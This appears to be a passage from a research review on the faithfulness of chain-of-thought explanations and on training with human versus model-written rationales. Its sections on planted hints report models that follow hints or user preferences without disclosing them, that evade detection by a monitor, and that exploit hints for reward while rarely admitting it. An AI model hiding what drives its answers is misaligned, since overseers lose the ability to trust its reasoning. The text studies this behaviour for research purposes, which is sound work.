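Fine-tuning on human rationales rewards a model for predicting the words a person wrote. The loss doesn't measure how the model picks its answer, and every model trained on a given dataset has the same target text.

In the windowsill example, one copy relied on the word "sunny" and the other inferred how sunlight affects ice, but both could lower the loss by learning the same sentence about melting. A low loss therefore shows only that a model's explanations resemble those in the dataset, and they may not describe how it reached its answers.

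This doesn't prove that such explanations are unfaithful. A reason-first model may learn to use the rationale it writes, and the explanation would then be faithful because the model had adopted the method it describes. An explain-after model can't do this. It might still describe its own method accurately, but human rationales can't teach it to, because they contain no information about that method. Comparing its explanations with human ones wouldn't show whether they are faithful. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, note that researchers have traditionally treated human explanations as the gold standard for both training and evaluation, but a close match with them is evidence only of plausibility.

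### Right answers with invalid traces

Validity is easier to test than faithfulness, because a program can check the trace against the problem without any information about what happened inside the network. In the maze experiments, models trained on swapped traces found correct paths without ever writing a valid trace, but no trace in their training data was relevant to its problem. Puduppully and colleagues tested models trained only on valid traces.

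The researchers trained models the size of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems modelled on GSM8K. One problem gives the number of manatees in a salt marsh and the number of certain organs in each manatee, then asks how many organs the marsh has. It also mentions irrelevant walruses in an estuary. The total number of organs per manatee doesn't appear in the text, so the model has to derive it. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so results wrap around to stay between 0 and 22, and 21 + 18 comes to 16. Each training trace defines only the quantities the question needs, one per sentence.

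The training problems needed at most 15 operations, and the test problems went up to 23. The table shows results in per cent, from 4,096 problems at each level.

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems answered correctly | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| Problems answered correctly with a valid trace | 98.3 | 77.0 | 39.7 |
| Correct answers that had an invalid trace | 0.5 | 7.5 | 31.6 |
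| Invalid traces among these with no fault visible in the trace alone | 95.0 | 78.1 | 51.2 |

At 23 operations, 750 correct answers came with invalid traces. Nearly half had a fault that a reader could find without looking at the problem, usually text that didn't fit the required format. The other 384 were well formed and had correct arithmetic, but nearly all used the wrong quantity at some step. Training for twice as long made little difference.

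A derivation with a wrong step can reach the right answer by luck, and modular arithmetic makes this common. Of the 377 traces whose fault was a step with the wrong inputs, 234 used a quantity that happened to have the right value or gave the right result. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero wiped out the error. Ordinary word problems have more possible values and fewer zeros, so the gap would probably be smaller there. The checker is also strict, since it rejects a step that takes the number 21 from the wrong animal even if the step needs 21.

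Answers were still more often correct when the trace was valid. The paper's counts imply that at 23 operations the model was right after 94 per cent of its valid traces and 32 per cent of its invalid ones. Checking a trace therefore helps a good deal in deciding whether to trust the answer, but a correct answer is weaker evidence of a valid trace as problems get harder.

### Features inherited from the training traces

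Ye and colleagues, who created iGSM, found that models trained on it compute only the quantities a question needs, and took this as evidence that the models plan ahead. But the training traces also computed only those quantities. Puduppully and colleagues showed that the brevity came from the training data by training another model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem. On problems with 15 operations, the share of traces with no unnecessary steps fell from 99.9 to 40.2 per cent. In 37.8 per cent of those problems there was nothing unnecessary to compute, so the new model almost always included unnecessary steps when there were any.

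Copying explains only part of the model's behaviour. When one training trace in ten was economical and the rest computed everything, 73.9 per cent of the model's traces had no unnecessary steps. Reproducing the training mix would have given about 44 per cent. One possible reason is that a needed quantity is a suitable next step in both kinds of trace, while an unneeded one is suitable only in traces that compute everything. The researchers always took the model's most likely next token, which would favour needed quantities.

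In a further test, Puduppully and colleagues changed the question but not the rest of the problem. Every training question had asked for the last quantity in a chain of calculations, so a model could look selective just by working towards the end of the chain. When the new question asked for a different quantity, some traces included steps that only the old question needed. At 20 operations, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4 to 3.7 per cent, and from 1.3 to 9.6 per cent on problems with more irrelevant sentences. They conclude that brevity is weak evidence of planning. That seems right, although more than 90 per cent of the correct answers contained only steps that the new question needed, so the model had learned more than a fixed routine.

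A model may do useful computation even when the trace it writes is invalid. In another experiment, the researchers scrambled the first 30 per cent of the sentences in every training trace. The resulting model wrote no valid traces, but it solved 75 per cent of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25 per cent for a model trained without traces. Training on traces swapped in from unrelated problems gave no such benefit. At familiar lengths, it produced a worse model than training without traces, which gave 88 per cent right answers.

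Puduppully and colleagues also say that they didn't measure faithfulness and that results from small models on artificial problems don't transfer directly to frontier systems. Their experiments do show that a model can learn the form of a derivation well enough to keep it even after the content has gone wrong. No validity check can show that a valid trace is unfaithful.

### Planting a hint

The most common test of faithfulness adds something to the prompt that is likely to change the answer, then checks whether the model's explanation mentions it. The basic procedure has four steps:

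1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours option B.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Read the chain of thought in those cases and count how many acknowledge the hint.

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test on 15 models with downloadable weights, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. Their hints were users' preferences, such as liberal politics or a taste for expert detail. Some appeared in the user's message, and others in the output of a software tool that looked up the user's emails or notes. A preference could be stated outright or only implied by the raw messages. A separate model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged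 whether the answer followed the preference and whether the trace recorded a decision to follow it, rather than only mentioning it.

The main measure is the share of all cases in which the answer follows the preference but the trace doesn't record the decision:

$$\text{UAR} = \text{CFR} \times (1 - \text{VCR})$$

CFR is the share of answers that follow the preference, and VCR is the share of those answers whose trace records the decision. UAR is the share of all answers that follow the preference without a recorded decision. If CFR is 50 per cent and VCR is 60 per cent, UAR is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent.

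On average, the models followed the preference in 43 to 58 per cent of cases, depending on how they received it. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when the same text came from the user. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. When a tool returned raw messages, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling followed the preference without recording it in about a quarter of cases.

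In one example, a user in Ohio asked what to say at a public meeting about resettling Afghan refugees, and a tool returned earlier messages in which the user sympathised with refugees. GPT-OSS-120B wrote in its trace that it should be balanced, then produced a one-sided case for resettlement. The trace never mentioned the earlier messages, but it listed Cleveland as a source of evidence, and one of those messages was about refugees in Cleveland.

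Telling the models to attribute information to its source didn't reliably help. It narrowed the disclosure gap between tools and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models got worse at disclosing preferences in user messages. The traces also did little to help GPT-5.6-Luna, a monitoring model, detect the tailoring. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and access to the traces added at most 0.02.

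### How much the rate depends on the measure

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested hints closer to the original kind on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions about academic subjects. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and Young scored the traces from those cases in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace relied on the hint. In the second, a program searched for telltale phrases, and a panel of three models judged the traces where it found none. The table shows the percentage of traces that acknowledged the hint for eight of the models, rounded to the nearest whole number.

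| Model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90 | 98 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85 | 95 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75 | 95 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68 | 99 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 57 | 80 |
| QwQ-32B | 56 | 67 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40 | 37 |

The overall rates were 69.7 and 82.6 per cent. For hints about a professor's opinion, they were 53.9 and 97.3 per cent. The phrase search accepted any trace that reported what the professor believed, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the answer depended on it. A trace that repeats the professor's view and then argues for the same option on other grounds could pass the phrase search but fail Claude's test. In a companion paper on the same traces, Young (2026) argues that faithfulness is not an objective, measurable property of a model. A milder conclusion is that a model can mention a hint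 without relying on it, and that a faithfulness percentage can't be interpreted without the definition used to calculate it.

How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on the kind of hint, so a good score on one kind doesn't reliably predict the score on another. As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, models acknowledged 79.4 per cent of hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5 per cent of hints about what the model had supposedly answered before. Model size made little difference. GPT-OSS-120B came second in Young's test, but in Gema and colleagues' test it often followed preferences without recording the decision.

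Readers who see only the final answer learn even less. Words associated with the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the traces but 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so a short reply without explanation would have been normal.

The rates most often cited come from *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 study by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic. According to Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young's figure for R1 is nearly twice as high. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The Anthropic researchers also found that traces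 were less faithful on harder questions, with relative drops of 44 per cent for Claude and 32 per cent for R1. Training that rewarded correct answers improved faithfulness only slightly. Young also reports that, in the Anthropic study, models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, before reasoning models existed. According to Young, they added misleading features to prompts for difficult reasoning tasks, such as a pattern in the position of the answers or a suggestion from an authority. The models' answers shifted towards the misleading option, and their step-by-step explanations didn't mention why.

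### What an unmentioned hint means

The hint test can show that an explanation is incomplete but not that it is complete, because a trace that mentions the planted hint may omit other influences. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looks for such omissions without planting anything. In one case, a model had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time and explained in its trace that the show was a big hit. The paper classes this explanation as missing the cause of the choice. It also describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which models answered "yes" both when asked whether X was greater than Y and when asked whether Y was greater than X. If a model's reasoning is sound, the reasons it gives for two contradictory answers can't both be what determined them.

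*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* offers two explanations for why a model's written reasoning leaves out a hint. Training may teach models to omit such information, or mentioning the hint may not help the model reach its answer. On the second explanation, the hint influences the steps the model writes, and the reasoning is not purely a justification made up afterwards.

Training on human rationales could help explain why a model doesn't disclose that a hint influenced its answer. People who write worked solutions don't say that they chose an answer because a professor chose it, so a model that learned their style would have few examples of such disclosure. This is a guess, because no experiment here compares the same model with and without training on human rationales. It also doesn't explain why DeepSeek-R1, in a study by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, acknowledged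 94.6 per cent of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

A reasoning trace can also be useful without naming every cause. In its assessment of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that the model's written reasoning is a good reflection of what it goes on to do. This helps a reader predict the model's actions, but it doesn't establish why the model chose them. *Would this change your answer?* also found actions that a reader couldn't have predicted from the preceding reasoning.

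### Editing the chain of thought

Lanham and colleagues took another approach in 2023. They changed a model's chain of thought and observed whether its answer changed. Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens and sells 30 pens. The model writes that 12 × 8 is 96, that 96 − 30 is 66, and that 66 pens are left. A researcher can then edit this text in several ways:

- Truncation cuts the text after "96" and asks for the answer at once. If the model usually gives the same answer however early the cut comes, it probably didn't need the later steps.
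- An inserted mistake changes "96" to "86" and lets the model continue. An answer of 56 shows that it used the altered number.
- Paraphrasing rewords the steps but keeps their meaning. If the answer changes, it may have depended on the exact wording.
- Filler replaces the steps with meaningless tokens, to test whether extra computation is enough.

Lanham and colleagues applied such tests to Claude models and found, according to Young, that answers depended on the chain of thought much more in some tasks than in others. Puduppully and colleagues summarise the result by saying that answers often stayed the same after the researchers cut or corrupted the chain of thought.

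If the answer doesn't change, the model may have arrived at 66 before it wrote anything, or it may have read "86" and corrected the mistake. The original trace was irrelevant only in the first case. A changed answer shows that the text influenced the answer. A model that had learned only to write convincing rationales, and ignored them when answering, would give the same answer after the edit. But a changed answer doesn't show that the rationale is complete. If a hint leads the model to write a biased argument and then follow it, editing the argument will change the answer, even though the text never mentions the hint.

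The editing test works only when the explanation comes before the answer. To test a model that explains after answering, researchers have to change the question instead. This limitation is a serious gap for research on human rationales, because several experiments that found gains from explanations, or tested their effect on shortcuts, put the explanation after the answer.

The difficulty of the task also matters. The Anthropic researchers were pessimistic about monitoring only in settings where the model doesn't need a chain of thought to do the task, and Gema and colleagues make a similar point about their own test. A calculation too long for a single pass through the network has to go through the written text, so the text must have some influence on the answer. But Puduppully and colleagues point out that a model may need its chain of thought and still write an incorrect derivation.

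Some systems are designed to avoid this problem. Young describes a method called Faithful CoT, in which a model translates the question into a program and a computer runs it. The answer comes from the program, so anyone can see how it was calculated. The method works only for questions that can be written as programs, and it doesn't show why the model wrote that particular program.

### Training for faithful explanations

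Explanations built from a model's own behaviour might teach it to describe its method, even if human rationales can't. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tested this on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu-2, a chat model. The models judged whether tweets were positive or negative, labelled SNLI's sentence pairs, and assigned news items to one of four topics. In each task, they answered first and explained afterwards.

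To build the explanations, the researchers replaced each word $w$ of the input $x$ in turn with the marker "[REDACTED]" and measured how much the probability of the model's answer $\hat{y}$ fell:

$$I(w \mid x) = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{-w})$$

Here $x_{-w}$ is the input with that word redacted. The word with the largest drop was used to build three kinds of target. For the tweet "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative, that word might be "hate". The attribution target is just the word. The redaction target is the sentence with the word redacted. The counterfactual target is the sentence with the word replaced by one that suits the model's second-choice label, giving "I love waking up early". Tulu-2 itself chose the replacement word.

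Doi and colleagues trained each model on 50,000 such explanations, mixed with 10,000 examples from its original chat training so that it wouldn't lose other abilities. To test each model, they asked it to explain new answers, edited the input as each explanation indicated, and gave the model the edited input in a fresh session. They counted an explanation as faithful if the model's answer changed. The table shows the percentage of faithful explanations before and after training.

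| Explanation and model | Tweets | SNLI | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, 7B | 12.0 → 30.0 | 19.9 → 45.7 | 24.8 → 19.9 |
| Attribution, 13B | 14.0 → 25.5 | 17.7 → 29.9 | 18.5 → 28.1 |
| Redaction, 7B | 10.2 → 27.1 | 24.4 → 35.5 | 23.7 → 32.3 |
| Redaction, 13B | 11.0 → 20.4 | 31.7 → 30.6 | 14.9 → 26.5 |
| Counterfactual, 7B | 17.3 → 24.1 | 7.6 → 17.0 | 8.7 → 24.9 |
| Counterfactual, 13B | 30.3 → 59.5 | 24.3 → 19.2 | 4.9 → 41.7 |

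The score rose in 15 of 18 comparisons and fell in the other three. Training on the correct labels alone usually lowered the score or barely changed it, so practice at the task doesn't explain the gains.

The scores look low partly because the test is hard to pass. Even the constructed attribution targets changed the 7B model's answer on only 34 per cent of tweets. With two possible labels, if any single word can flip the answer, the word that lowers the answer's probability most will do so. One-word attributions could therefore have scored at most about 34 per cent for the untrained model. On the remaining tweets, every one-word explanation would fail the test, including one that named the most influential word. A rise from 12 to 30 per cent is large relative to that limit.

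### Whether the test rewards its own answer key

For attribution and redaction, Doi and colleagues use the same measure to build the targets and to score the explanations, based on what happens when "[REDACTED]" replaces a word. The models had to predict this effect on new text, so they weren't just repeating memorised answers. But a sentence with a word blacked out is an unusual input, and the model's reaction to it may not reflect the role the word played in the original answer. Doi and colleagues call their targets "pseudo-faithful" and don't claim to know the true explanations. Another measure might rank the same explanations differently, since Dhaini and colleagues found that two faithfulness metrics can disagree substantially about a model's explanations.

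The counterfactual test is more independent because it uses a replacement word and does not allow the "[REDACTED]" marker. The 13B model's counterfactuals show the largest gains in the table, although its score on SNLI fell.

The attribution results also call for caution because, according to the paper's figures, attribution training lowered the 13B model's accuracy from 81 to 65 per cent on SNLI and from 82 to 60 per cent on news topics. Doi and colleagues describe accuracy as not significantly changed. A model that has become worse at a task may also give less stable answers, which almost any edit would be more likely to flip. Instability can't explain all the gains, since the 13B model kept its accuracy on news topics after redaction or counterfactual training and its scores still rose. Redacting random words from the same inputs would show how much of the improvement comes from instability.

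Transfer to other tasks and explanation styles is better evidence that the models had learned something general, but it was uneven. After attribution training on tweets, the 13B model's attribution score rose by 7.2 points on SNLI and 4.4 on news topics. Redaction and counterfactual training transferred poorly to other tasks. Attribution training on tweets also improved the other two styles of explanation on the same task. Redaction was likely to improve, because it tests the same erasure in a different format. The counterfactual gain is stronger evidence of general learning, because the model had to produce an altered sentence after training only on single words.

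When the prompt allowed any number of words, the 13B model's attribution score on tweets rose from 23 to 44 per cent. Longer lists flip answers more easily, so Doi and colleagues also compared explanations with the same number of words. Only the attribution score improved consistently at every length.

They argue that the models didn't learn a fixed trick, because a model trained on tweets listed words such as "not" and "hate" for tweets but "Iraq" and "Google" for news. That rules out a fixed vocabulary, but the models may still have learned a general habit of naming whichever word is most typical of the label, which a person could also do without knowing anything about the model. One way to check would be to test one model's explanations on another model. If they flipped the other model's answers just as often, the training would have taught the first model about tweets and news rather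 than about its own behaviour.

*CRoS* (2026) trains models with a "causality reward" based on scrambled chains of thought and reports gains in both accuracy and faithfulness. It measures faithfulness with planted hints, which is a different test from the one used in training. Each hint suggests a wrong answer to an open-ended question that the model had answered correctly, so the model is unlikely to produce the hinted answer by chance.

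Gema and colleagues warn that training models to disclose what influenced their answers might teach them stock phrases instead of accurate reporting. A higher rate of acknowledgement could come from those phrases alone. Researchers could check by including hints that don't change the answer. A model that had learned only the phrases would often credit those hints too.

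## Explanations written by people compared with those written by models

Explanations written by people may help a model reach better answers, even though they contain no information about how the model reaches its answers. For years researchers treated these explanations as the best training text available, but by 2025 several experiments had found that text written by models worked better. Much of the difference depends on what the people wrote and which models produced the text it was compared with.

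### What crowd workers wrote

*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* examined CoS-E and ECQA, the two sets of crowd-written rationales for CommonsenseQA. One of the researchers sorted every rationale in CoS-E's development set and found that 88 per cent added no background knowledge beyond the question and its answer. Crowd workers who compared the two sets on 120 questions found background knowledge in 86 per cent of ECQA's rationales and 30 per cent of CoS-E's.

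One question is about what you wait alongside in a reception area, and the options are people, a motel, a hotel, a chair and a hospital. The CoS-E rationale, "People waiting alongside with when you're in a reception area", restates the question with the answer filled in, so it explains nothing. It also gives away the answer, as the rationale about Mexican coffee did. Better explanations, such as ECQA's, give away answers too. Annotators who saw the rationales and options but not the questions picked the right answer in 78 per cent of cases for ECQA and 43 per cent for CoS-E.

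The study reports that including 5 per cent of the human rationales in training improved accuracy by 47 per cent in relative terms, from 40.7 to 59.9 per cent. This gain was on the roughly 4 per cent of test questions whose rationales added knowledge without leaking the answer. The model, a small T5, also read a human rationale with each test question, so the result doesn't show that it had become better at answering questions without one.

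The starting figure is also doubtful. The paper gives 40.7 per cent as the score without rationales, but the label-only model seems to have been given rationales at test time too. It scored between 40.7 and 46.8 per cent on the four subsets that make up the test set. Those scores can't average to the 57.0 per cent it got from questions alone, but they fit the 46.1 per cent it got when the researchers added CoS-E rationales. Much of the 19-point gain may therefore come from learning to process an unfamiliar kind of input. When tested without rationales, the models trained with them did worse than the label-only model's 57.0 per cent. They scored 53.8 per cent after training with 5 per cent of the CoS-E rationales and 48.2 per cent after training with all of them.

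The QuaRTz dataset gives cleaner evidence. It pairs questions about physical and other quantities with general statements that don't leak the answer, such as one about denser substances being heavier. T5 scored 81.5 per cent when it was trained with all the statements and given one with each test question. The label-only model scored 70.9 per cent from the questions alone. So a model can use relevant knowledge it is given, which is a weaker claim than saying that explanations teach it to reason.

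ECQA's careful rationales also contained a shortcut, because they always explained the right option first. After training with 5 per cent of them in their original order, T5 got 93.9 per cent of questions right when the test rationales kept that order, and 76.7 per cent when the researchers shuffled the sentences in them.

The researchers then trained T5 to imitate the human rationales and used its output to train new models. These models did slightly worse than those trained on human rationales, even when both were given human rationales at test time. They scored 76.7 per cent against 78.5 per cent on CoS-E, and were three or four points behind on ECQA. When T5 supplied the test rationales too, accuracy stayed below 47 per cent, which was worse than when models answered from the question alone. Human rationales were the better training material in this comparison, but the alternative came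 from a small model trained to imitate crowd workers.

### How STaR replaced most human rationales

Also in 2022, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, in *STaR*, showed that a model could write nearly all of its own rationales. Their method repeats a loop:

1. Start with a pretrained model, a large set of questions with known answers, and a few worked examples. For CommonsenseQA, ten examples were enough.
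2. Put the examples in the prompt and have the model write a rationale and an answer for every training question.
3. Keep each rationale that ends in the right answer.
4. Where the model was wrong, give it the right answer as a hint and ask for another rationale. If it now reaches that answer, keep the rationale but delete the hint, as if the model had never needed one.
5. Fine-tune the original model on all the rationales kept, then use the improved model to start again from step 2. Stop when accuracy levels off.

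Without the hints, the model would learn nothing from questions it can't yet answer. The rest of the loop approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If $J$ is the expected number of right answers, the direction in which training should move the parameters is

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\hat r_i,\hat y_i}\bigl[\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p(\hat y_i, \hat r_i \mid x_i)\bigr]$$

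where $\hat r_i$ and $\hat y_i$ are the rationale and answer that the model writes for question $x_i$, and $y_i$ is the known answer. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is zero for a wrong answer, so wrong attempts drop out of the sum, just as they drop out of STaR's training set.

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA it scored 60.0 per cent after label-only training, 68.8 per cent with STaR but no hints, and 72.5 per cent with STaR and hints. A fine-tuned GPT-3, about 30 times as large, scored 73.0 per cent. On GSM8K, STaR raised accuracy only from 5.8 to 10.7 per cent.

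Zelikman and colleagues didn't train a copy of GPT-J on CoS-E, so these results don't show that the model's own rationales taught it better than human ones would have. They asked 20 crowd workers to rank rationales for questions that the STaR model had answered correctly, and the workers were 74 per cent more likely to prefer the model's rationale to the human one. They take this as a sign of how hard it is to get good rationales from crowd workers, which fits the low quality of CoS-E. They don't claim that the model explains as well as people do.

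The loop requires known correct answers and a model that beats chance before training starts. GPT-2 was too weak to start the loop, even on addition. Yes-or-no questions are a problem because a guess passes the filter half the time, even if the rationale is bad.

### Human solutions and synthetic ones, right and wrong

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) directly compared training on human-written and model-written solutions, a comparison missing from STaR. They fine-tuned small base models on human solutions, on synthetic solutions with right final answers, and on synthetic solutions with wrong ones. To make the synthetic sets, they sampled 64 solutions to each problem from a stronger model, usually Gemma-2-27B-IT, and picked one right and one wrong where both existed.

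Besides MATH and GSM8K, the experiments used MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks, and Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Countdown has no human solutions. Gemma-2-27B-IT generated all the synthetic solutions. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

| Test and model | Untrained, four examples in the prompt | Human solutions | Synthetic, right answers | Synthetic, wrong answers |
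|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 17 | 23 | 19 |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 19 | 22 | 23 |
| MATH, Gemma-2-9B | not given | 30 | 34 | 32 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35 | 56 | 52 | 53 |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 25 | 29 | 38 | 40 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 39 | 58 | 59 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67 | 70 | 70 | 69 |
| MBPP, Gemma-2-2B | not given | 22 | 29 | 26 |
| MBPP, Llama-3.1-8B | not given | 40 | 49 | 43 |
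| MBPP, Qwen2.5-1.5B | not given | 28 | 47 | 45 |
| Countdown, Gemma-2-2B | 6 | none exist | 36 | 16 |
| Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | none exist | 38 | 21 |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9 | none exist | 34 | 18 |

On MATH, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B both scored 23 per cent after training on synthetic solutions, compared with 17 and 19 per cent after training on 7,500 human-written ones. Without either kind of training, they scored 12 and 13 per cent with no examples in the prompt, and 17 and 19 per cent with four worked examples. Training on the human solutions therefore raised their scores only as much as four examples did, and it may have taught them little beyond how to set out an answer.

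The scores are the highest that each model reached at any point in training, so they overstate how well all the models typically did. Averaged over the whole run, Llama scored 17 per cent on MATH with human solutions, 18 with correct synthetic ones and 15 with incorrect ones, so its gain from correct synthetic solutions nearly disappears. The result for Gemma-2-2B is more reliable. Its best scores over five random seeds averaged 16.2 per cent with human solutions, 22.3 with correct synthetic ones and 18.3 with incorrect ones, and varied by less than a point. The GSM8K gains for Gemma-2-2B and Llama also remain when scores are averaged over the run.

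Qwen2.5-1.5B is an exception on MATH. It solved 53 per cent of the problems without examples or further training, and no training set raised that by more than three points. Human solutions worked as well as any synthetic set, including one generated by a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. Chandra and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned about as much of this kind of mathematics as it could. On the programming tasks, however, it gained a great deal from synthetic solutions.

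Solutions with wrong answers can help because much of their reasoning is sound. Chandra and colleagues read ten solutions with wrong answers and ten with right answers from Gemma-2-27B-IT. Six of those with wrong answers had only minor faults, while four of those with right answers had faulty reasoning. One problem was to count the possible programmes of four courses that include English and at least one of two mathematics courses. The model counted the same three programmes three times and got nine, which happens to be right. Filtering by final answer therefore separates good reasoning from bad only roughly. Filtering mattered most on Countdown, where solutions with right answers roughly doubled the score, presumably because a nearly correct calculation is of little use in that task.

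### Text that is close to the model's own

Chandra and colleagues' main explanation is that a model learns more easily from text that resembles what it would write itself. At the start of training on MATH, Gemma-2-2B had a loss of 0.86 per token on human solutions and 0.57 on correct synthetic ones, so it typically gave the next token a probability of about 42 per cent in the human text and 57 per cent in the synthetic text. On this account, much of the training on human solutions goes into changing how the model writes, much as a long rationale can outweigh a short label.

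In one test, Gemma-2-27B-IT reworded the human solutions while keeping the same steps and answers. Training on the reworded solutions raised Gemma-2-2B's score on MATH from 17 to 20 per cent and Gemma-2-9B's from 30 to 37 per cent, the larger model's best result on any training set. On the programming tasks, rewording added 5 to 18 points. The mathematics was still human, so something about the original wording must have held the models back.

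It's less clear that the human solutions did worse because they were unlike the model's own writing. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and is the exponential of the average loss per token. Rewriting lowered it only from 3.996 to 3.873, a reduction of about 0.03 in that loss. That seems a small change to explain a seven-point gain. In the example Chandra and colleagues print, the rewrite also adds the closing line that the test prompt specifies, which the human solution lacks. Some of the improvement could come from details like this.

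Another experiment shows that closeness isn't enough. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B-IT write completely flawed solutions. In one, a simple question about the number of lemons in lemonade involves multiplying by the square root of 24. They mixed these into the right synthetic solutions in increasing proportions:

| Share of flawed solutions | Gemma-2-2B on MATH | Loss at the start of training |
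|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.57 |
| 25% | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 12% | 0.58 |
| All | 8% | 0.59 |

The model's loss was about the same on the flawed solutions as on the good ones, but training on the flawed ones lowered its score below the 12 per cent it had without training. The synthetic set kept its advantage over human text until a quarter of its solutions were nonsense. Correct reasoning therefore matters a great deal when the solutions are similar in style.

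A model also can't learn from text it already predicts perfectly, because the loss is zero and training changes nothing. The most useful text is probably familiar in wording but better in content than what the model usually writes. STaR's training sets have this property because the filter keeps only the model's more successful attempts.

### A thousand traces, or fifty

Two projects in early 2025 showed how few long traces a strong model needs. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had a Google reasoning model, Gemini Flash Thinking, write a trace for each. They used model-written traces even for 182 questions from a Stanford doctoral exam that came with handwritten solutions. They then selected 1,000 questions for quality, difficulty and variety, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on those questions' traces.

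On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the model's score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent. It reached 56.7 per cent when the researchers added the word "Wait" to stop the model from finishing early. Training on 1,000 randomly chosen traces gave 36.7 per cent and training on the full set gave 53.3 per cent, though with so few problems only large differences are meaningful. An automatic grader marked only 53.6 per cent of the 1,000 training solutions as correct. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to reason from its general training text, and that the traces only activated this ability.

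In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested that idea by changing the model. They trained on 817 hard problems, choosing the solutions from official answers, human experts and several AI models. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct reached 57.1 per cent on AIME 2024 and 94.8 per cent on a sample of MATH. Qwen1.5-32B, an older model of the same size, reached only 10.0 and 60.4 per cent after training on the same data. The newer model had seen much better mathematical text in pretraining.

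In a separate test on 500 problems, Ye and colleagues graded solutions on five levels for organisation, explanation and self-checking. Training on the best solutions instead of the worst added about 15 points on AIME. Because the grading ignored who wrote each solution, this result doesn't show whether people or models are the better source.

Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) compared the two sources directly in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*. They recruited former competition mathematicians to solve 50 problems and write down their thinking in far more detail than a textbook would. When the first version helped a model little, the volunteers revised it three times. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on each version, and on QwQ-32B-Preview's traces for the same problems. They tested the fine-tuned models on 256 competition problems, with 64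 attempts at each.

| Training data | Examples | Average length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ traces with right answers | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3% |
| QwQ traces with wrong answers | 50 | 3,303 | 21.2% |
| Human: detailed thinking | 50 | 2,679 | 5.5% |
| Human: labelled stages, such as "But wait..." | 50 | 2,840 | 5.0% |
| Human: simple cases first | 50 | 3,088 | 3.9% |
| Human: steps in order of discovery | 50 | 3,171 | 4.5% |
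| The last human version, edited by a model | 50 | 1,367 | 10.0% |
| Solutions from a model without long reasoning | 4,953 | 1,214 | 11.5% |

The untrained Qwen2.5-32B scored 5.4 per cent with 20 QwQ traces in its prompt, so training on the human versions gave no measurable improvement over prompting. Length doesn't explain the failure, since the human solutions were nearly as long as QwQ's. Phrases such as "but wait" don't explain it either, since adding them to the human text didn't help, and removing the most common ones from QwQ's traces left accuracy at 18.7 per cent.

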